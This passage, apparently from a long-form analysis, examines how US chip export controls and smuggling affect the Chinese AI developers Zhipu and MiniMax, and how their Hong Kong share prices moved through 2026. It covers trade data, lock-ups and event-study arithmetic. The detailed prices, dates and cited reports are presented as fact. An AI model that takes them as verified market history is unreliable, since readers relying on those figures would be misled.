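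Part of their evidence comes from trade statistics. By value, China records 75 times more imports of Taiwanese servers than Taiwan records in exports to China. China counts goods by where they were made, whereas Taiwan counts them by where it first ships them, so a server that travels through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figures. They acknowledge that such mismatches are normal and that the category includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China. The prices are stronger evidence, because servers in the Indonesian and Malaysian trade averaged US$350,000 to US$450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines but about right for ones with eight advanced Nvidia chips.

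SemiAnalysis sells data on chip supply and has long argued that smuggling is widespread, so it has some interest in a high estimate. Its estimate is a national total and does not show whether Zhipu or MiniMax benefited. Both companies rent from Chinese clouds and might not know where every chip came from. Even if neither used smuggled chips, other companies' use of them left more lawful capacity for everyone else.

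The new licence requirement for Southeast Asia could therefore reduce supply inside China as well as abroad. Supply was already tight before the rule came out, when a rack of B300s was selling for US$2.8 million on the black market, according to Downing. BIS has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip licensing, which gives Malaysia and its neighbours a reason to check shipments themselves. But Nanos and colleagues believe that the largest source of diverted chips is the United States itself, and licences for Malaysia will do little to stop diversion from there.

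### The dispute over whether the rule will work

Supporters of the rule argue that it made little sense to ban shipping chips to China but let Chinese companies rent them abroad, since a chip trains the same model in Singapore as in Shanghai. BIS says in the rule that Chinese companies could use such models to develop weapons, spy on computer networks or disrupt them. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, told CNBC that the aim was to "close off indirect access", according to Stan.

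Critics think the rule will hurt American companies and help Chinese ones in the long run. EconoTimes argues that developers who cannot rent Nvidia's chips will invest in Chinese processors and more efficient methods, and that Nvidia could lose business as a result. Zhipu has increasingly used Chinese chips since its shortage in early 2026, which offers some support for this argument.

But Chinese developers already had strong reasons to use Chinese chips, and the main obstacle was limited production. The November rule may make that worse by reducing the ways foreign chip factories can show that they are allowed to make an advanced chip for a designer from a restricted country. Chinese designers would find it harder to have their processors made abroad, as would Zhipu if it went ahead with the custom chip it was considering.

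The critics' argument also gives shareholders little reassurance in the near term. Even if the rule leads to much better Chinese chips in 2029, Zhipu and MiniMax still have to train competitive models in 2027. They raised about HK$47 billion between them in July, so they can afford to pay more for chips for some time, if they can find any to rent.

### What Washington could do next

The administration could also reinstate a suspended rule that would extend the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension only until 10 January 2027. If the suspension ends then, any majority-owned Zhipu subsidiary would face the same restrictions as its parent, including businesses Zhipu has bought since the listing.

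Such a short extension suggests that Washington wants to keep the measure as a bargaining tool, so a trade deal could also end it. Relations were not improving in November. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures over the remote-access rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). If Beijing retaliated by discouraging purchases of American chips, both governments would be limiting Chinese developers' access to them.

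The US government could also reduce demand for the companies' products. American politicians have proposed keeping Chinese models out of US government contracts. Federal agencies were never likely to be important customers, especially for a company on the Entity List. But a ban that covered contractors could affect more customers, because a software company with a few federal clients might use an American model for all its work to avoid maintaining two versions of its product.

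Some of that lost use would not reduce the developers' revenue, because an American company that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines usually pays the developer nothing. The revenue at risk comes from businesses that pay Zhipu or MiniMax directly to process their requests. MiniMax is more exposed than when it listed, because developers and businesses accounted for about 63% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 29% in the first nine months of 2025.

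## Did the share price reflect the risk?

Share prices do not settle whether buyers in January weighed the danger from US chip controls and accepted it, or gave it little attention. Anyone who expects a company to run short of chips should pay less for its shares, but Zhipu's and MiniMax's prices moved so far during 2026 that different dates support different explanations. In mid-April, Gordon (2026), in *Manycore, the first of the Hangzhou ‘Little Dragons’ to go public*, put the gains since listing at about 650% for Zhipu and 450% for MiniMax. By late November, MiniMax's shares cost less than in the January sale, and Zhipu's had lost more than four-fifths of their June price.

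| 2026 | Zhipu, HK$ | Multiple of offer price | MiniMax, HK$ | Multiple of offer price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price | 116.20 | 1.0 | 165 | 1.0 |
| First day's close (8 and 9 January) | 131.50 | 1.1 | About 345 | 2.1 |
| Mid-April | About 870 | 7.5 | About 910 | 5.5 |
| Peak | At least 2,240 (June) | 19 | 1,330 (March) | 8.1 |
| 13 July | 1,645 | 14 | 222.80 | 1.4 |
| 26 November | About 293 | 2.5 | About 94 | 0.6 |
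| 27 November | 350.40 | 3.0 | 111.20 | 0.7 |

The April and June prices are estimates. The April prices are based on Gordon's percentages. The June price is HK$1 trillion, the market value that Zhipu passed on 22 June according to *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release* (Feng, 2026), divided by Zhipu's 446 million shares. The prices for 27 November come from *港股国产大模型双雄联袂走强 智谱、MINIMAX-W盘中均大涨超18%* (2026), a bulletin in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, and the percentage gains it reports imply the prices for the day before.

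By 27 November, an investor who had put equal sums into both companies at the offer prices had made about 84%, all of it from Zhipu. Shares bought at their peak had lost 84% for Zhipu and 92% for MiniMax.

### How few shares investors could trade

Zhipu sold 37.4 million shares in January, but its cornerstone investors could not sell theirs for six months. *Zhipu AI, MiniMax shares to test Hong Kong market as lock-ups end* (Chan, 2026) reported that the end of this lock-up in July freed 25.68 million shares. At HK$116.20 each, those shares had cost HK$2.98 billion, which matches the cornerstone total in Zhipu's allotment results. Other investors held the remaining 11.7 million shares, or 2.7% of the company, which is consistent with Zhipu's statement that locked-up holders owned 97%.

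Those 11.7 million shares were worth about HK$1.5 billion at the first day's close. The public had just ordered HK$252 billion of shares, mostly with borrowed money. One per cent of those orders, about HK$2.5 billion, would have been enough to buy every tradable share. MiniMax similarly had about 12.6 million tradable shares, or 4% of the company.

A company's market value is its latest share price multiplied by all its shares, including those that nobody can sell. Zhipu's share count had risen from 440 million to 446 million by July, probably because the banks had used their over-allotment option. Even with the extra shares, only about 17 million could be traded when Zhipu was worth HK$1 trillion, so trading in less than 4% of the company set the value of the rest.

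Because few shares were available to trade, sceptics had little influence on the price. Investors who think a price is too high can sell any shares they own, or borrow shares, sell them and hope to buy them back at a lower price. Holders under a lock-up generally cannot lend their shares, so there were few to borrow. Most people who worried about Zhipu's chips could only stay away, and the most enthusiastic buyers set the price. The cornerstone investors had probably studied the company most closely, but they were not allowed to sell. The price in the first six months was therefore a poor guide to what well-informed investors thought of the chip risk.

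### The end of the lock-ups

The July lock-up expiry freed 150 million of MiniMax's 314 million shares, raising the tradable portion from around 5% to more than half. At Zhipu the tradable portion rose only to about 10%, because most of its earlier shareholders had to wait a full year to sell.

Stevan Tam of the broker Fulbright Financial told Chan that investors might want to lock in profits and large sales of new shares could add to the pressure. Zhipu fell 14.6% on 6 July, the day before its lock-up ended, and MiniMax fell 3.3%. Zhipu's shares then jumped on 9 July, even though the company was selling HK$31.4 billion of new ones (Cao, 2026, *Shares soar as Zhipu AI and Iluvatar CoreX launch secondary placements*). They fell more than 19% the next day, while Hong Kong's main index, the Hang Seng, rose 0.6% (第一财经, 2026, *港股收盘｜恒指涨0.6% MINIMAX跌超9%*).

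MiniMax fell 17% on 13 July to close at HK$222.80, its lowest since listing. *China's Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI* (Jiang, 2026) reported that AI shares fell across Hong Kong and mainland China that day, so the newly tradable shares were not the only cause of MiniMax's fall.

Most of MiniMax's fall came before July. When it sold new shares that month, the price of HK$268 was already 80% below the March peak. Investors who expected many more shares to come onto the market in July had a reason to sell in June, but they had other reasons too. 证券时报's *MiniMax股价冲高回落，新一代大模型M4完成国产芯片推理部署* dates the rapid part of the fall from the release of MiniMax's M3 model on 1 June. It also lists the lock-up expiry, larger losses, stronger competition and pressure on the supply of computing power, without estimating how much each mattered.

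More Zhipu shares will probably become tradable in January 2027. The company had 487.6 million shares at the end of November, of which 263.1 million were listed, according to its monthly return, *智谱:股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月* (2026). If investors can trade all the shares Zhipu has issued since early July, about 85 million of the listed shares are tradable. The other 178 million or so probably belong to holders with a one-year lock-up. Investors considering the stock in November therefore had a reason unrelated to chips to wait before buying.

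### How to read a one-day move

To judge how much of a move came from news about the company, analysts first subtract the part that the wider market would explain:

unexplained move = share's move − β × market's move

Beta (β) measures how strongly a share usually responds to the market. A share with a β of 2 tends to rise 2% when the market rises 1%.

Zhipu rose 37% on 21 July, while the Hang Seng slipped 0.04% and the Hang Seng Tech index rose 1.32%. If Zhipu's shares tended to move twice as much as the Tech index (a β of 2), the index's rise would account for 2.6 percentage points of the gain and leave about 34 unexplained. The shares closed at HK$1,219, up about HK$329. Across roughly 466 million shares, that added HK$153 billion, or nearly US$20 billion, to the company's value.

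The report that Zhipu had built a data centre with Chinese chips could have caused the rise only if traders had heard the news elsewhere, because Chang published the story at 8:42 that evening, hours after trading ended. The same story included a second piece of good news about computing power, the purchase of XCore Sigma. The shares had also just dropped from HK$1,645 to about HK$890 in a week. The rise recovered less than half of that loss, and shares that have fallen so fast often rebound as bargain hunters and short sellers buy.

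US$20 billion is also a large rise to attribute to a data centre that Zhipu, judging by its accounts, had probably not paid for. Relief about chips may well explain some of the rise, but there is no way to separate its effect from the rebound.

The choice of benchmark also affects whether a fall in the share price looks specific to the company. On 2 July Zhipu fell more than 16%, which was not unusual among similar companies. MiniMax fell over 14% that day, and the chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong fell over 10% and 13% respectively. Compared only with the Hang Seng, which rose 0.76%, Zhipu's fall would look like a response to bad news about the company.

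### Reactions to chip news

Zhipu's shares fell 23% in late February, during its shortage of computing power. This is the clearest case of a chip shortage hurting the price, though investors may have disliked Zhipu's poor handling of the shortage just as much. Investors soon saw a benefit in scarcity too. The shares rose 11.5% on 7 April, when Zhipu raised its API prices by 10% and released the GLM-5.1 model for anyone to download.

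The market's reaction to the November rule on remote access is harder to judge, because the shares fell before the rule was announced. At 9:50 a.m. on 16 November, MiniMax was down more than 13% and Zhipu more than 10%, according to bulletins from 证券时报. It was still Sunday evening in Washington, and the Commerce Department announced the rule on Monday. MiniMax fell 20.5% over the three days to 18 November. If it closed the first day down 13%, it fell only about 9% more in the two sessions after the announcement.

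Investors may have expected the news in an announcement, so a small fall in the share price afterwards does not mean they think it harmless. If investors think a rule that would halve a company's value is 60% likely, the shares should trade at 70% of what they would be worth without it, and fall by 29% when the government confirms the rule. If investors were 95% sure, the shares would fall by only 5%. Traders had seen reports since August that officials were studying remote access, and on 9 November they learned that Nvidia was itself limiting rentals.

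Other news was moving the sector too. Nvidia's shares rose over 31% on 23 November when Jensen Huang returned as chief executive, so his departure had probably hurt other AI shares as well. 每日经济新闻's *港股大模型股高开低走 智谱震幅近20%* (2026) reported that Zhipu rose 15% the next morning but was down 3% at HK$329.40 before noon.

The relative size of the two shares' falls suggests that the rule did matter. Zhipu fell further than MiniMax when both dropped on 2, 6 and 10 July, but MiniMax fell further on 16 November and again on 20 November, the day after the rule took effect. MiniMax depends more on foreign data centres, so investors worried about the rule should have sold it first. On 25 November it fell another 13.8% to HK$87.40, its lowest close. By the next morning, Chinese newspapers were reporting that Nvidia had stopped shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. But the gaps between the two shares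 on 16 and 20 November were only a few percentage points and could be chance.

The reported delay to GLM-5.5 had no visible effect on Zhipu's share price. By 27 November the news had reached the European trade press, where Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, wrote that Zhipu was now aiming for the end of the year. Zhipu's shares rose 19.6% that day. Investors are unlikely to have welcomed the delay, and MiniMax's shares rose 18.4% without one, so a common factor was probably lifting both.

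Technology shares were recovering generally at the time. The broker Debon Securities also argued that Anthropic's stock-market listing gave investors a yardstick for valuing Chinese developers. Zhipu had also released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters, on 23 November. It passes data through the same parts of the model repeatedly, which is meant to make it as capable as a model with two or three trillion parameters, a saving that a developer short of chips needs.

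### MiniMax's jump in December

MiniMax's next big move was also connected to chips. The shares rose over 19% on 3 December (马, 2026, *港股大模型“双雄”齐涨，MINIMAX涨超19%*) and over 17% on 4 December, after being up more than 45% during the day. On the second day, Zhipu rose just over 2% and the Hang Seng fell 1.17% (东方财富网, 2026, *港股光通信、光模块、PCB走弱，科网股普跌*), so the rise reflected news about MiniMax.

MiniMax had released M4, a model with 2.74 trillion parameters that runs on Huawei's Ascend 950DT and on a chip from Alibaba. M4 stores a quarter as much information about each token of a conversation as the previous version and moves most of it to ordinary solid-state drives, so it needs less of the chip's scarce fast memory. In SemiAnalysis tests cited by 证券时报, an Ascend chip running M4 produced three times as many tokens as Nvidia's far more powerful GB300 running Moonshot's Kimi K3.1, with both serving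 each user at the same speed. The two chips ran different models, so much of that advantage may come from M4's design.

MiniMax announced M4 on the evening of 3 December, after the first day's rise, so the announcement does not easily explain that rise. The model also eases only part of the risk. MiniMax adapted M4 to Chinese chips for inference but did not train it on them, according to 每日经济新闻's *股价大涨超40%！MiniMax，重磅发布* (2026).

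### Did investors weigh the risk?

The February fall and the July jump suggest that investors did not think the chip risk was small, even if chips caused only part of each. Otherwise, news about computing power should have barely moved the shares.

If investors had thought the risk large but worth taking, they would have reacted to such news and paid more for Zhipu as its supply improved. November fits this fairly well, but the summer does not. Zhipu's value peaked in June, when it was still short of capacity. By late August it had more chips and far higher sales but was worth about US$62 billion, half its June peak. Investors may have been expecting tighter US rules, but they had not seemed worried about those in June.

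On this view, it is also hard to explain why Zhipu did so much better than MiniMax in the spring. Zhipu was on the Entity List and MiniMax was not, yet Zhipu's shares more than doubled between mid-April and late June, while MiniMax's were falling and had lost about 70% by early July. Investors seem to have rewarded Zhipu for the reception of GLM-5.2. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source*, linked the release to an effort by Chinese developers to win users put off by rising American prices. Dina (2026), in *Zhipu share sale*, pointed to the gap that Anthropic left when it shut down Fable 5, and asked whether Zhipu could justify its valuation. On 18 June, Zhipu's shares rose over 26% while the Hang Seng fell 1.59%.

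Scarce shares and enthusiasm explain prices in the first half of the year better than chip risk does. Prices swung hugely without any news about chips and weakened as more shares came onto the market, as one would expect from scarcity and enthusiasm. In June Zhipu was briefly worth US$128 billion, about a quarter of OpenAI's value in January. A buyer at the offer price could have treated success on that scale as unlikely, but five months later investors were pricing the shares as if Zhipu had already achieved it.

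A shortage of tradable shares cannot alone have held prices up, since MiniMax began falling in March, when only about 17 million of its shares could trade. When few shares are available, changes in investor sentiment move the price more in either direction. Zhipu's fast revenue growth gave investors some reason for enthusiasm, but they paid about 128 times its annualised revenue at the June peak and only about 14 times in late November. By then more shares were trading, the price depended less on enthusiasm, and news about chips probably affected it more.

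### Why a higher price does not refute the warnings

A share price combines everything investors expect, so it can rise while the chip problem gets worse. Suppose investors think a developer would be worth HK$100 billion with all the chips it wanted, and deduct 40% for shortages, which leaves HK$60 billion. Demand then raises the value without shortages to HK$300 billion, but a worse shortage raises the deduction to 60%, which leaves HK$120 billion. The share price has doubled, although the shortage now costs the owners HK$180 billion instead of HK$40 billion.

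The warnings also covered a longer period than most trades. Lin Junyang's 20% odds were for the next three to five years, so someone who agreed with him could still have bought Zhipu in January and sold it in June at a large profit. MiniMax's lower price in November does not prove Lin right either, because investors had several other reasons to sell.

The share price affects how much computing power the companies can afford. Zhipu was already considering a large share sale in late June, when its shares had risen about 2,000%, according to The Business Times' *Zhipu said to weigh multibillion-dollar share sale in Hong Kong* (2026). At the HK$1,588 a share it got in July, Zhipu would need to issue about 5 million new shares, or 1% of the company, to raise US$1 billion. At HK$350, it would need to issue 22 million, or nearly 5%.

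Zhipu also owes RMB20.1 billion on interest-free bonds due in 2027, which holders can exchange for shares at HK$892.50. Unless the share price more than doubles from HK$350, Zhipu will probably have to repay the bonds in the same year it needs to pay for training its next base model.
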